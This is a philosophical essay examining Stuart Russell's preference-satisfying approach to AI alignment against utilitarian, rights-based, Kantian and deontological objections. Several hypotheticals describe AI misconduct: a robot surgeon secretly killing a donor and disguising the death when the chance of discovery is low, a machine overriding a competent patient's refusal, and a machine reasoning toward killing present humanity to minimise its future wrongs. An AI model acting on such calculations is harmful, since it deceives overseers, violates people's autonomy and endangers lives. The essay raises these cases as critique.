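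A chatbot can avoid many of these conflicts by giving people different answers. If half of all users get a utility of 1 from one answer and 0 from another, and the rest have the reverse preferences, any single policy averages 0.5, while a chatbot that can tell the groups apart averages 1. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) extends the best possible guarantee to every group in a chosen collection at once, even when the groups overlap. In an experiment with people's ratings of four coffees, its method had an average distortion of 1.08 for the group it served worst, compared with 1.28 for ordinary Nash learning. This works because people can drink different coffees, but they have to share a climate policy, so a machine that recommends one has to choose between their preferences.

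## Moral convictions and malicious wishes counted as preferences

People often disagree about shared policies because they have different moral convictions, and Russell's machine is supposed to respect these convictions by counting them as preferences. On page 218 of *Human Compatible*, he gives people's unhappiness at a broken moral rule some, but not infinite, weight. How well this protects the rule depends on how many people feel that way and on what everyone else wants.

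### The arena in numbers

One can test this on Tasioulas's example of Romans eager to see Christians fed to the lions. Suppose there is one victim, who loses 1,000 units of utility by dying, and 10,000 spectators, who gain 0.2 each. The crowd gains 2,000 in total, so a machine that adds up utilities favors the killing by 1,000. Now suppose that some other Romans believe the killing is wrong, and that each of them loses 1 if it goes ahead:

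| Number of objectors | Effect of the killing on total utility |
|---|---|
| None | +1,000 |
| 500 | +500 |
| 2,000 | −1,000 |

The objectors' convictions do affect the result, as Russell says they should. The machine spares the victim if more than 1,000 people object. But most of the objectors would think the killing just as wrong if nobody else minded. If the arena sold another 10,000 tickets, it would take more than 3,000 objectors to save the victim, although the killing would be no less cruel.

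The machine also has to count convictions in favor of the games. If 1,500 Romans believe that the gods demand the games, and each would gain 1 from seeing the gods obeyed, the total now favors the killing by 500, even with 2,000 objectors.

Russell has good reasons not to give the objectors infinite weight. If he did, a single person with an absolute conviction could veto anything, and two people with opposite absolute convictions would require the machine to subtract infinity from infinity. Infinite weight also violates an axiom of expected utility, which implies that someone who prefers a large prize to a small one would accept a low enough chance of disaster to get the large one. A person who would not accept any risk of taking part in a murder, however low, violates this axiom. The machine can represent how much she would give up to prevent a murder, but not her belief that nothing could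 justify one.

Another defense of Russell is that public killings frighten people, much as Goodin says hanging an innocent person would. Russell makes the same point on page 219 about taking a living person's organs to save five others. If 50,000 Romans each lost 0.05 from worrying that they might be next, the total loss of 2,500 would be enough to rule out the killing. But if the authorities choose victims only from a sect of 1,000 people, and every member loses 0.5 from fear, the total loss is only 500 and the killing still produces a net gain of 500. Counting fear therefore gives less protection to small sects, which are usually the ones that need it.

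Dworkin (1981), in *Is There a Right to Pornography?*, calls such arguments goal-based. A goal-based argument against censorship is that it would do more harm than good in the long run, while a rights-based argument is that it would be wrong even if the community were better off with it. Counting the fear and disapproval of other Romans gives the victim only a goal-based defense.

### Distress and conviction

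Russell mentions unhappiness in his explanation, but people cannot be unhappy about a killing they never hear of. If the organizers held the games in secret, the 2,000 objectors would feel no distress, and the total would again favor the killing by 1,000. Under Russell's wide definition of preference, the objectors would still not get what they want, so the machine would have to count their preference as well as their feelings about the killing.

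In *Utility, informed preference, or happiness*, the economist Yew-Kwang Ng (1999) distinguishes between minding what happens to others and being concerned about them. People *mind* what happens to others if it makes them happy or unhappy, and they are *concerned* about others if they would choose to help them even if doing so made them less happy. To show that pure concern exists, Ng imagines that the Devil makes you choose between two buttons. The first gives you 1,000 trillion units of happiness and sends everyone else to hell. The second gives you 999 trillion units and everyone else 100 trillion. You will forget the choice at once, so you cannot feel guilty later. Most people would press the second button, although it would make them less happy than the first.

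Ng thinks a society should count the feelings but not the pure concern. Suppose that 800 of the 2,000 objectors are sick with distress, and the other 1,200 disapprove firmly but calmly. By Ng's method, the killing wins by 200, because the calm objectors do not count. Someone who distrusts strong emotions on moral grounds might have no influence on the result.

Ng concludes that utilitarians should maximize happiness rather than preference satisfaction, which would mean abandoning Russell's first principle. A utilitarian who wants to keep preferences still has to answer Ng's objection that counting pure concern gives some people more than their share.

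### How external preferences count people twice

The complaint is better known from the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin. The entry *Preference* in The Penguin Dictionary of Philosophy describes his distinction between external preferences and personal ones, which concern what one does or gets oneself. If Alice and Bob both want to be rich, a utilitarian should count both wishes. But Alice may also have an external preference that Bob be poor, and counting that too would give Bob's interests less than equal weight. Dworkin believed that external preferences should not count because people have a right to equal consideration when a society distributes goods and opportunities.

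Kind wishes distort the total in the same way. Ng gives an example with a selfish person, here called Alice, and a caring one, Bob. Policy X gives Alice a well-being of 2 and Bob 7, and policy Y gives Alice 6 and Bob 2. Policy X has the higher total well-being, 9 to 8. But Bob's utility is his own well-being plus half of Alice's, so his utility is 8 under policy X and 5 under policy Y. Total utility favors policy Y, 11 to 10, because it counts Alice's well-being one and a half times and Bob's only once.

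Russell's own model of altruism has this feature. In the model on page 228 of *Human Compatible*, where w is a person's own well-being, the two utilities are:

U_A = w_A + C_AB w_B

U_B = w_B + C_BA w_A

The number C_AB is a caring factor, which measures how much Alice cares about Bob. Robbie the robot maximizes the sum:

U_A + U_B = (1 + C_BA) w_A + (1 + C_AB) w_B

The more Bob cares about Alice, the more her well-being counts. Russell notes that Robbie will therefore typically leave a nice Bob with less well-being than a selfish Alice, merely because Bob is nicer. He replies that Bob would be at peace with this and would even resist a transfer of resources from Alice to himself, since it would lower his overall happiness (p. 229).

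This does not follow from the model. Suppose Robbie has 13 units of food to divide, and each person's well-being is the square root of the amount they get. If Alice cares nothing for Bob and Bob's caring factor is 0.5, Robbie maximizes the sum of their utilities by giving Alice 9 units and Bob 4. Their well-being is then 3 and 2, and Bob's utility is 2 + 0.5 × 3 = 3.5. An equal division would raise Bob's utility to about 3.8, so he would welcome a transfer from Alice that made their shares equal. Bob would also welcome a small transfer from a selfish Alice whenever Robbie has maximized the sum and both people have some resources. Such a transfer barely changes the sum, so Bob gains about as much utility as Alice loses.

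Russell's example of a father and his newborn daughter makes the unequal division seem natural. But most people would favor the baby anyway, because she cannot look after herself.

Leaving out all external preferences would solve this problem, and Ng reports that by 1995 Harsanyi wanted to exclude even altruistic ones. But a conviction about how to treat other people is also an external preference. The Romans who object to the killing want nothing for themselves, so a machine that followed Dworkin's rule would ignore their objection. Russell could then no longer say that his approach accommodates people's moral theories.

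Harsanyi can accept this more easily than Russell, because he did not use moral convictions as an input. *A Critical Consideration of Harsanyi's Preference Utilitarianism* (Kaneko and Nzitat, 2007) represents each person in his theory by two sets of preferences, private and ethical, and aggregates the private ones. In such a theory, people should form their moral convictions after weighing everyone's private preferences. *Extended preferences and interpersonal comparisons* discusses a related reason to separate private and ethical preferences. People can prefer something for moral reasons unrelated to well-being, and such preferences are poor evidence of who is better off.

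Ng's compromise is to count the distress that people feel about others. Suppose one of two people must die, one with no close friends and the other with many loving relatives. Ng thinks most people would hope that the second survives, because the relatives' grief is real suffering that the total has not yet included. Grief surely matters, but this method gives a victim of the arena more protection if many people love her than if nobody would miss her.

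Some external preferences are neither kind nor cruel. Sen and Williams imagine that Mr. A does not want to read a certain book, and wants even more strongly for Ms. B not to read it (pp. 6–7). If he gains 3 units of utility when she leaves it unread and she would gain 2 from reading it, total utility is higher if she doesn't read it. Sen and Williams think his weaker wish about his own reading could matter more, since he may have a right to decide what he reads but not what she reads. The economist James Mirrlees, a defender of utilitarianism, proposed ignoring some wishes like the one about Ms. B, arguing that Mr. A could simply decide not to be unhappy about her reading.

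### Hare's fanatic

Hare counted all preferences, including cruel ones, and defended doing so in his essay in the collection that Sen and Williams edited. He admits that the fanatic, someone who pursues an ideal with extreme intensity, had given him much trouble in earlier work. His rule is that people count their own ideals only as the desires of one affected person. This solves the problem for most fanatics, because their desires are much weaker than the combined desires of the people they would harm.

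Hare accepts that his theory would tell people to satisfy a Nazi's desire to live without Jews if that desire outweighed all the suffering that getting rid of them would cause (p. 30). He replies that no actual Nazi wanted anything so intensely. He also thinks it is unfair to test the theory against ordinary people's moral reactions to such a far-fetched case, since those reactions developed for cases that people are likely to meet.

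Hare's first reply works much better against one fanatic than against the arena case. No spectator there wants anything very intensely, and their preferences outweigh the victim's only because there are so many of them. A live broadcast could plausibly draw 100 million viewers, and an average gain of slightly more than 0.00001 per viewer would then outweigh the victim's loss of 1,000.

Hare's discussion of sadists is more useful. He argues that the victim's suffering is normally more intense than the sadist's pleasure, that sadists can often find substitute pleasures or even be cured, and that letting them act on their desires has enormous side effects. A capable machine would look for substitutes. If chariot races gave each spectator 0.15, the crowd would gain 1,500 without any deaths, which is more than the killing's net gain of 1,000. But if the races gave each spectator only 0.05, the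 crowd would gain 500, and the calculation would still favor the killing. Hare's defense may show that the theory seldom recommends cruelty in practice, but the victim's survival still depends on how much the spectators enjoy the substitute.

### Malice, envy and pride

In the essay that Sen and Williams reprinted, Harsanyi says that a utilitarian should exclude "all clearly antisocial preferences, such as sadism, envy, resentment, and malice" (p. 56). This is separate from correcting people's mistakes, because a sadist could be well informed, reason carefully and still want to hurt people.

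Russell has a similar worry about a robot that serves a sadist. On page 216 of *Human Compatible*, he imagines a Harriet who enjoys other people's suffering. Her robot would look for undetectable ways to cause it, and would then have to report back so she could enjoy the results. On page 229, he quotes Harsanyi and says it seems reasonable for designers to put a cautious "thumb on the scales of justice" in such cases.

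In Russell's model, malice is a negative caring factor. If Alice's caring factor toward Bob, C_AB, is −0.5 and Bob is indifferent to Alice, his well-being counts half as much as hers. With more people, Bob's weight in the total is 1 plus the sum of everyone else's caring factors toward him, so mild dislike from many people can be as dangerous to him as one person's hatred. If 100 people each have a caring factor of −0.01 toward him, his weight is zero. If 200 people do, his weight is −1, and the machine would count harm to him as a benefit in itself.

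Russell admits that outright sadism is less common than envy and pride, which have much the same effect. He repeats a story from the economist Jeffrey Sachs about a farmer in Bangladesh who had lost his house, his fields, his animals and a child in a flood. The farmer said he was pretty happy, because his neighbor had lost his wife and all his children. In note 31 on page 319, Russell lets E stand for Alice's envy of Bob and P for her pride at being better off:

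U_A = w_A + C_AB w_B − E(w_B − w_A) + P(w_A − w_B)

Collecting the terms gives

U_A = (1 + E + P) w_A + (C_AB − E − P) w_B

Suppose Alice has a caring factor of 0.1 and scores 0.2 each for envy and pride. Her utility is then 1.4w_A − 0.3w_B. She cares about Bob a little, but she would give up some of her own well-being to reduce his.

Designers could also tell the machine to ignore envy and pride. Russell doubts that this is easy, because an Alice who cares a lot about Bob but envies him can look just like an Alice who cares a little and feels no envy. In his formula, a caring factor of 0.5 and envy of 0.25 give Alice a utility of 1.25w_A + 0.25w_B, while a caring factor of 0.2 and no envy give her w_A + 0.2w_B. The first is exactly 1.25 times the second, so both versions of Alice would make the same choices between outcomes for herself and Bob. But if the machine removes the envy, Bob's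 well-being adds 0.5w_B to the first Alice's utility and only 0.2w_B to the second's. The machine cannot tell from her choices between these outcomes which weight is right.

Envy can also look like a moral conviction. When Alice has 3 and Bob has 9, an envious Alice with E = 0.5 has a utility of 0, the same as the egalitarian Alice in the earlier example. A machine that misclassifies the egalitarian as envious and ignores her supposed envy will choose the unequal plan, which totals 12, over the equal one, which totals 10. It could tell the two apart by observing what Alice does when she is ahead, because only the egalitarian would want to reduce her own lead. However, it would seldom be able to observe this in poor people, who are rarely ahead.

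Russell also warns that pride and envy are so common that ignoring them could have large effects, and that people's self-esteem may depend on them. People value much of what they buy partly because it is better than what others have. Sen and Williams add that removing the malice from a person's preferences may make the rest too inconsistent to support a numerical scale (p. 9).

### Whether excluding malice takes a moral judgment

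Harsanyi could say that excluding malice adds nothing new to utilitarianism, because the reason for counting preferences is also the reason for leaving malicious ones out. He thinks all moral commitments to other people are based on goodwill and human sympathy, and goodwill toward Alice is no reason to help her hurt Bob. A malicious person remains a member of the moral community, but the hostile part of their personality has no claim to be considered (p. 56).

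Dworkin's argument makes excluding malicious wishes look more like correcting a counting error. The machine ignores Alice's wish that Bob be poor because counting it would deny Bob an equal share of consideration, so it need not judge the wish wicked. But the argument starts from a right to equal consideration, which is also a moral principle. The argument would also exclude kind wishes, which Russell wants his machine to count.

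Sen and Williams reply to Harsanyi that no purely formal test picks out antisocial preferences (pp. 9–10). Excluding all preferences whose satisfaction frustrates someone else would exclude every competitor's wish to win, and excluding all preferences that involve disapproving of other preferences would exclude many moral attitudes, such as Harsanyi's own objection to envy. Sen and Williams conclude that his motive for excluding antisocial preferences is simply moral. Harsanyi partly concedes the difficulty in a footnote, saying that a satisfactory theory of which interests are legitimate would be a major step forward.

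Retribution is a good test of the distinction between moral convictions and malicious wishes, because many people believe that murderers deserve to suffer even if punishing them prevents no further crimes. In a note on page 319 of *Human Compatible*, Russell treats revenge-based punishment as a form of malice and says that an equally effective policy of deterrence and prevention can replace it. This is a reasonable view, but it is the utilitarian one, and a retributivist would say that a machine designed around it has classified a theory of justice as a vice. If the machine instead counted the wish for retribution as a moral conviction, people who simply enjoy cruelty could describe their wishes in the same way.

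A defender of Russell could justify excluding sadistic preferences by appealing to people's preferences about machines. Most people would probably rather live with machines that ignore sadism, if only because they might become its victims. Designers would then not have to make the judgment themselves, but the exclusion would again depend on how many people favored it. If most Romans enjoyed the games and had no fear of becoming victims, they might want their machines to respect the custom.

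Sen and Williams seem to be right that excluding malice takes a moral judgment. It is a very good judgment, and Harsanyi is right that it fits with wanting to help people. But a malicious wish is still a preference in Russell's wide sense, and his first principle, that the machine should realize human preferences, doesn't require those preferences to be benevolent. Designers who exclude a sadist's wish don't directly break Russell's rule that AI researchers should not decide what people ought to want, since the sadist may keep his wish, but they have still decided which wants deserve satisfaction.

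### What the arena crowd wants

Excluding malicious preferences saves the victim only if the spectators want the victim to suffer. Some may just like lions and excitement and not care what happens to the victim, which in Russell's terms is a caring factor of 0. They might be delighted if the victim fought bravely and escaped unhurt, whereas a malicious spectator would be disappointed. Russell distinguishes malice from ordinary selfishness, in which Alice is content for Bob to lose if she gains, and he proposes no special treatment for selfish preferences.

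Suppose that 6,000 of the 10,000 spectators are malicious and the other 4,000 merely enjoy spectacle. If the machine ignores the malicious spectators' preferences, the crowd gains 800, which is less than the victim's loss of 1,000, so the victim lives. But if only 3,000 are malicious, the other 7,000 gain 1,400, and the killing produces a net gain of 400. Under this rule, the victim is safer when more of the spectators are malicious.

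Better information would remove some of the demand for the killing. If spectators want the victim dead because they believe that Christians caused a famine, Harsanyi would count what they would want if they knew the truth. A machine might also satisfy those who want a spectacle with a convincing fake. But some may insist on a real death, just as a person may want real friends rather than the illusion of friends. It is hard to say whether they insist out of malice or a taste for authenticity, and they may not know which it is.

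Dworkin's rule is no more reliable here. The victim's death happens to someone else, but the spectator gets to watch the show, so the wish to watch looks personal. Some spectators may enjoy the show only because they despise Christians. *A Liberal Theory of Social Welfare* (Chang, 2000) treats personal preferences that depend on external ones as a separate problem, and the arena example shows why. If the machine counts this enjoyment, contempt for Christians still affects the total. Excluding it requires determining why each spectator enjoys the show.

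Designers who want to save the victim whatever the crowd's motives cannot rely on excluding malicious preferences. They could instead give priority to the worst off, or add a side constraint against killing people for entertainment. They could also have the machine ignore any pleasure that requires someone's death. That would stop the games, but it would also rule out a fight to the death between volunteers, unless the designers decided that consent makes a difference.

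## Deontological objections from rights and respect for persons

A side constraint against killing people for entertainment would protect the victim in the arena no matter how large the crowd was or what it wanted. Many deontologists think rights in general work this way. Robert Nozick gives the best-known defense of this view in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974).

### Why a right is not a heavy weight

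Giving every rights violation a large negative weight would not stop a machine from committing one violation to prevent several. Suppose a mob wrongly blames Alice for a crime and will kill five other innocent people unless Robbie, the robot, kills her. If each killing of an innocent person counts as −w, killing Alice causes a loss of w and prevents a loss of 5w, for a net gain of 4w. Raising w from 1,000 to 1 million only strengthens the case for killing her. If w is infinite, Robbie has to compare one infinite loss with another.

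Nozick called this approach a "utilitarianism of rights" (quoted in Campbell Brown's *Consequentialize This*, 2011). It minimizes rights violations instead of maximizing total happiness, but otherwise keeps the utilitarian structure. In Nozick's view, Alice's right is a limit on what anyone may do to her, not a goal to advance by whatever means work. Robbie may hide the five people, call the police or argue with the mob, but he may not kill Alice.

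Nozick's main argument, which LibreTexts' *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* summarizes, starts from the fact that people often give something up now for a greater benefit later. This makes sense within one life because the same person makes the sacrifice and gets the benefit. This reasoning does not carry over to a society, which has no life of its own. If Robbie kills Alice, five other people benefit, but Alice loses her only life and gets nothing in return (p. 33). Essential Scholars (2022) adds that, for Nozick, side constraints protect people's capacity to shape their lives according to their own plan (p. 50).

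This is a good argument against treating the total as all that matters, but it does not show that Alice's right should prevail against any number of deaths. *Side constraints, Lockean individual rights, and the moral basis of libertarianism* (2011), a chapter on Nozick's book, similarly criticizes his discussion for sliding from "to some extent" to "entirely". Nozick left open whether a constraint still holds when breaking it would avert a catastrophe.

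*Deontology and safe artificial intelligence*, by the philosopher William D'Alessandro (2024), describes a moderate view that many deontologists hold today. On this view, the reasons against harming someone are much stronger than the reasons for providing a corresponding benefit, but not infinitely stronger. It might therefore be acceptable to kill one person to save a million, though not to save one. Weights can represent this view, but only if Robbie gives extra weight to killings he commits. If he weighs each of those 1,000 times as heavily as a death he fails to prevent, he will not kill Alice to save five people, but he would kill her to save 1,001.

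### Organs taken in secret

On page 219 of *Human Compatible*, Russell considers the objection that a utilitarian would take a living person's organs without permission to save five others. He answers that such a policy would make life intolerably insecure for everyone, so a utilitarian would not even consider it.

Suppose each of the six lives is worth 1,000 units of utility to the person living it. Killing one person to save five produces a net gain of 4,000. But if a million people find out and each loses 0.01 from fear, the total loss is 10,000, and the killing does more harm than good. The real loss would probably be much greater, since many people would avoid hospitals. Russell is clearly right about a policy that everyone knows of.

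But people cannot be frightened by something they never discover. Suppose a robot surgeon records the donor's death as a complication of routine surgery, and the probability of discovery is p. The expected gain is 4,000 − 10,000p, which is positive whenever p is below 0.4. A human surgeon would need accomplices and could rarely be confident of keeping the secret, but a very capable machine might be. Russell expects loyal machines to hide their crimes (p. 216). A machine that serves everyone could hide its actions just as well, and would have a reason to do so whenever secrecy increased the total.

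Russell also replies to deontologists that machines may do better by following moral rules than by calculating each case from scratch (pp. 217–218). A robot surgeon that often misjudges the risk of discovery should follow a rule against taking organs. But if it knows that its risk of discovery is only 1 percent, obeying the rule forgoes an expected 3,900 units each time. The rule is therefore least useful for the machines that are best at concealment, which people would have most reason to fear.

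A better reply would be that people who know what a machine maximizes can work out what it would do in secret. They would fear every hospital with such a machine, even if no killing were ever discovered. Designers therefore have a good utilitarian reason to build in a public ban that the machine cannot override. This seems to justify the ban, but the reason has little to do with the donor. If the public trusted the machines blindly, there would be no fear to prevent, and this argument for the ban would fail.

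A preference utilitarian can also say that a secret killing still frustrates the preferences of people who want to live in a world without such killings. Crooked Timber (2003), a blog by academics, defends a view of this kind. It suggests that the intuition against a doctor who acts wrongly is only as strong as people's preference for not living in a world where doctors act that way. The post also asks what people would prefer if they did not know who they would be. They might choose a world in which parents give their own children special attention over one in which everyone maximizes the general good, so preference utilitarianism can permit parents to do so.

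That test protects the donor less than it protects parents. Someone with an equal chance of being any of the six people in the organ case has a five in six chance of surviving if the surgeon kills the donor, and a one in six chance otherwise. If nobody else would ever know, a self-interested person would prefer the killing. People who still object probably do so because they think it is wrong, and Russell's machine would give their conviction only a finite weight. Nozick would reply that the donor never had those odds, because he was always the healthy one, and that he never agreed to a gamble.

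### Duties rewritten as outcomes

Perhaps the problem is what the machine maximizes rather than maximizing itself. In 1993, the philosopher James Dreier described how to turn almost any moral theory into a form of consequentialism by counting whatever the theory considers relevant to an act as part of the outcome. If the theory forbids breaking promises, a broken promise becomes a bad consequence. If the ban is absolute, the broken promise becomes so bad that no amount of any other good can make up for it. *Consequentializing and Its Consequences* gives the example of an absolute ban on lying, which becomes roughly the view that each agent should assign infinite disvalue to her own lies.

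Philosophers call this consequentializing. According to Douglas Portmore's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, many people are attracted to the idea that one should bring about the best available outcome, but not to what utilitarianism requires. Ranking outcomes differently might let them keep the idea and avoid the unattractive results. If this method worked for every moral theory, maximizing something would not commit Russell's machine to any particular theory.

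Brown shows that the method has limits. He counts a theory as consequentialist if exactly one complete ranking of possible worlds always picks out the right acts, whoever is choosing and whatever the options are. He proves that a theory passes this test if and only if it meets three conditions:

1. Agent neutrality. The same options are right no matter who is choosing.
2. No moral dilemmas. There is always at least one right option.
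3. Dominance. If one option is right and another is wrong in the same situation, the wrong one is never right in any other situation where both are available.

Side constraints violate agent neutrality. Suppose that in one possible world Alice kills an innocent person and Bob kills nobody, and that in another Bob kills an innocent person and Alice kills nobody. Whichever of them has the choice must choose the world in which he or she does not kill. No single ranking of the two worlds can require this of both Alice and Bob, because it would have to put each world above the other.

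A natural response is to make the ranking relative to the agent, so that each person tries to minimize their own killings. One could say that everybody then has the same aim, just as two runners both aim to win a race. Brown replies that a single such ranking would have to compare Alice's record in one world with Bob's record in another. Nobody ever faces that choice, so many different rankings imply the same actions, and none of them is *the* good that everyone ought to maximize.

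This is a rather technical reason for rejecting agent-relative rankings, and a consequentialist could drop the requirement that there be only one ranking. It also doesn't stop engineers from using agent-relative rankings. The version of Robbie that counts its own killings 1,000 times as heavily as other deaths already has one, and it can maximize that ranking like any other.

Theories with several absolute prohibitions can violate the condition against dilemmas. If Robbie cannot avoid violating somebody's right, every action available to him is wrong under such a theory. Brown thinks moral dilemmas are implausible, so he considers ruling them out an advantage of consequentialism. Designers are likely to agree, since the machine has to do something.

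Dominance causes trouble for theories that accept less than the best, including Harsanyi's, which lets an act fall short of the best by a fixed amount V. With V = 20, the results match an example of Brown's, in which a theory permits any act that achieves at least 80 percent of the best available total:

| Total utility of the available acts | Acts permitted |
|---|---|
| 120, 100 and 80 | 120 and 100 |
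| 100, 80 and 60 | 100 and 80 |

The act worth 80 is wrong in the first case and right in the second, although the act worth 100 is available in both. No fixed ranking of outcomes can produce both verdicts. So by Brown's test, even Harsanyi's theory stops being consequentialist when it permits people to spend an evening reading a novel.

Brown also suggests how deontologists can avoid the awkward claim that people sometimes ought to do less good than they could. If "the good" means whatever everyone ought to maximize, deontologists can deny that there is any such thing. He compares it to phlogiston, a substance that eighteenth-century chemists believed burning objects released, but which does not exist.

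The more serious difficulty for Russell is where the ranking comes from. *Deontology Is Compatible with Act-Consequentialism*, a guest post on the philosophy blog Daily Nous, defends the idea that agents should bring about the available world they *ought* to prefer, whereas Russell's machine learns what people *do* prefer. Some people may well want machines never to kill an innocent person, even to prevent five killings by others, but the machine would weigh their preference against everyone else's. A firm limit would have to come from the designers, and Russell says they should not decide what people's preferences ought to be (p. 220). Consequentializing shows that a machine could respect rights by maximizing something, but not by maximizing the realization of human preferences.

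### Two readers and one book

Rights can also conflict with preferences even when everyone shares them. Amartya Sen (1970) proved this in *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal* without adding up utilities. His example has two readers, called Prude and Lewd, and one copy of a book that Prude considers pornographic. Prude would most like nobody to read it, but if somebody must, he would rather read it himself than expose Lewd to it. Lewd would like to read it, but he would enjoy making Prude read it even more, as the philosopher G. A. Cohen explains in a passage quoted in Crooked Timber's *Lewd and Prude* (2009). Lewd's last choice is that nobody reads it.

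Suppose that each of them has the right to decide whether he reads a book. Then:

- Nobody reading is better than Prude reading, because that choice is up to Prude.
- Lewd reading is better than nobody reading, because that choice is up to Lewd.
- Prude reading is better than Lewd reading, because both of them prefer it.

Each of the three outcomes is worse than one of the others, so none is best. Anyone who wants a best outcome has to give up either somebody's right or the Pareto condition, which the third comparison relies on.

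This matters for Russell because a machine that realizes human preferences can hardly reject the Pareto condition. Replacing the sum with another aggregation rule does not help. The following utilities fit the two men's rankings:

| Outcome | Prude | Lewd | Sum | Product | Worse-off person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody reads | 10 | 1 | 11 | 10 | 1 |
| Prude reads | 5 | 10 | 15 | 50 | 5 |
| Lewd reads | 1 | 5 | 6 | 5 | 1 |

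All three rules tell the machine to give the book to Prude, the only person who does not want to read it.

Sen's critics Hillinger and Lapham argued that liberals have no general presumption in favor of free choice when one person's choice affects others' welfare. Prude is upset if Lewd reads the book, so on their view the principle of liberalism does not apply. Sen replied in 1971 that this liberalism would protect a person's freedom only if nobody else objected, and he called it an "empty box". It would not address privacy or minority rights.

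Others, including Nozick and the economist Robert Sugden (in *Liberty, Preference, and Choice*), have argued that Sen's theorem mischaracterizes liberty. Nozick thought that Prude's right makes the decision his, not that it makes a world in which he leaves the book alone better than one in which he reads it. If Prude and Lewd each use their rights as they please, Prude leaves the book alone and Lewd reads it. There is no contradiction, but both would have preferred Prude to read it instead.

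Prude and Lewd could fix this by agreeing that Prude will read the book and Lewd won't. Cohen doubts that the result would be illiberal, and he seems to be right if both men freely agree to it. A machine that respected their rights could suggest the deal and wait for them to accept. But once Lewd has handed over the book, Prude would rather not read it, so somebody might need to enforce the deal. Theorists have tried to resolve the conflict in other ways. Zamora Bonilla reports that one of them, Chung, proved in 2019 that rights may conflict with the Pareto condition even under more sophisticated assumptions than Sen's.

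If a right is a power to decide, a machine with complete information about people's preferences may still need to determine whose decision it is. Under Russell's principles, the machine treats people's choices as evidence of what they prefer, but those choices have no further authority.

### A patient's refusal

This difference between evidence and authority is central to a Kantian objection. Immanuel Kant held that we must treat people as ends, never merely as means, because they can act out of respect for the moral law, a capacity he called humanity. In *Humanity Compatible*, the philosopher Ava Thomas Wright (2023) considers Russell's model an important innovation, but she argues that his machines would misunderstand the people they serve by interpreting everything a person does as an attempt to satisfy preferences. People can also have moral reasons to adopt goals, such as helping others,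 or to refuse certain acts, such as breaking an important promise.

Wright gives the example of a patient who refuses a treatment because she fears the pain, even though she knows the treatment would serve her overall good. According to Wright, under an economic model of rationality the refusal can only be a mistake that better information would correct. Kantians would say she is acting irrationally by giving in to her fear. Wright worries that a machine built to satisfy preferences would conclude that the patient "really" wants the treatment and would force or manipulate her into having it. If she strongly objected to manipulation, the machine would at best treat her like a child who won't take her medicine.

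A Kantian machine would assume that the patient wants to be happy and needs the treatment for that, but it would not assume that she has really chosen the treatment. It would respect her decision first, and only then help her overcome her fear. Wright thinks the preference-satisfying machine would reverse these priorities, helping with the fear in order to get the treatment done and valuing the patient's consent only as a means to her good.

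Wright's description of the economic model does not quite fit Russell's proposal, in which the machine allows for irrational choices and could recognize that the patient is giving in to fear. But this makes Wright's worry more serious, because a machine that distinguishes what people choose from what they prefer has a reason to override their choices.

Russell would probably answer that an uncertain machine has a reason to defer, but that reason depends on the patient's answer carrying information about what the treatment is worth to her. Suppose the machine assigns a 90 percent probability to the treatment being worth +50 to her and a 10 percent probability to its being worth −50. Treating her has an expected value of 0.9 × 50 − 0.1 × 50 = 40, while obeying her refusal has a value of 0. If she is so frightened that she would refuse in either case, her refusal is no evidence of which case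 is true, so the machine should go ahead. It will stop only if being forced would harm her by more than 40, which makes her control over her own body depend on how much she minds losing it.

Doctors generally accept a competent adult's refusal without any such calculation, and most patients would want machines to do the same. Russell's machine could learn this preference too. But Wright argues that the patient's decision should settle the matter even if the machine finds that she would not much mind being overruled.

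Wright's alternative also has difficulties. Suppose the patient is delirious with fever and pushes the doctor away. The machine probably would not have to obey that gesture to respect her will, so it needs some test of when a refusal expresses a person's will. Such a test might resemble Harsanyi's requirement that a person be in a suitable state of mind. The machine would also have to infer what she has willed from the same words and behavior that Russell's machine would use. Still, once both machines had established that the patient was competent, Wright's would stop when she refused, while Russell's might first calculate whether to stop.

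### What machines do not have

Russell says that it makes "all the difference in the world" that his principles are for machines, which have no rights of their own (p. 214). Deontologists typically believe in two kinds of reasons that depend on who is acting. Some are permissions, such as Harriet's permission to read a novel when she could be doing more good. Others are restrictions, such as the rule that she must not kill one person to save five.

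Russell's reply gives good grounds for removing the permissions, since Robbie has no projects of its own to protect, but much weaker grounds for removing the restrictions. In Nozick's account, the reason not to kill Alice is that she is a separate person with one life to lead, which is just as true when a robot kills her. A machine might be exempt if the only reason were the guilt the killer would bear.

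*Autonomised harming* (Eggert 2023) examines a complication. People normally decide whether it is permissible to harm someone by considering rights and duties, but artificial agents have neither. If Robbie has no duties, perhaps he cannot wrong Alice, but the people who built him and put him to work do have duties. A hospital that installed a robot surgeon knowing that it would secretly take organs could not defend itself by saying that no human performed the surgery.

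### Whether deontological machines would be safe

D'Alessandro argues that giving machines a deontological morality would not necessarily make them safer. He defines a safe machine as one that does not unduly harm or endanger people, and focuses on harms as extreme as human extinction. A machine could follow a respectable moral theory perfectly and still be unsafe in this sense.

One danger comes from the moderate deontologist's belief that avoiding harm matters much more than providing benefits. Suppose a typical life contains 100 units of pleasure and 40 of pain. If causing pain counts three times as much as causing pleasure, creating that life has a value of 100 − 3 × 40 = −20. A machine that reasoned like this would conclude that people should not have children, even though their children would be glad to be alive.

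The machine might even conclude that it should do almost nothing. D'Alessandro describes an argument by the philosophers Andreas Mogensen and William MacAskill, which starts from the fact that everyday actions slightly change when people conceive children, and therefore which children are born. Anyone who delays a couple on their way home may help to cause a new person's existence, along with every harm that person will suffer or inflict. Doing nothing merely allows harms, which many deontologists consider less bad than causing them. D'Alessandro does not think this argument succeeds, because he accepts the reply that causing harm is no worse than allowing it if the action, judged beforehand, does not raise anyone's risk of harm. A designer would have to make sure that the machine also applied this principle.

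Most deontologists would not expect a machine that opposed procreation to kill anyone, because deontological restrictions normally govern an agent's own actions and don't require it to stop others from doing wrong. But D'Alessandro points out that a machine might aim to prevent its own future wrongs. If it expected people to use it to create 10²³ new beings, it might kill the roughly 10¹⁰ people alive now to commit fewer wrongs in total.

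This result depends on treating a restriction as something to minimize, which is what Nozick objected to in a utilitarianism of rights. A side constraint in his sense would forbid the machine to kill people now, whatever it might do later. However, D'Alessandro cites several philosophers who think people should violate a few rights now if they must do so to keep themselves from violating more later. Designers are also used to giving machines quantities to maximize or minimize, so they could easily write the dangerous version by accident.

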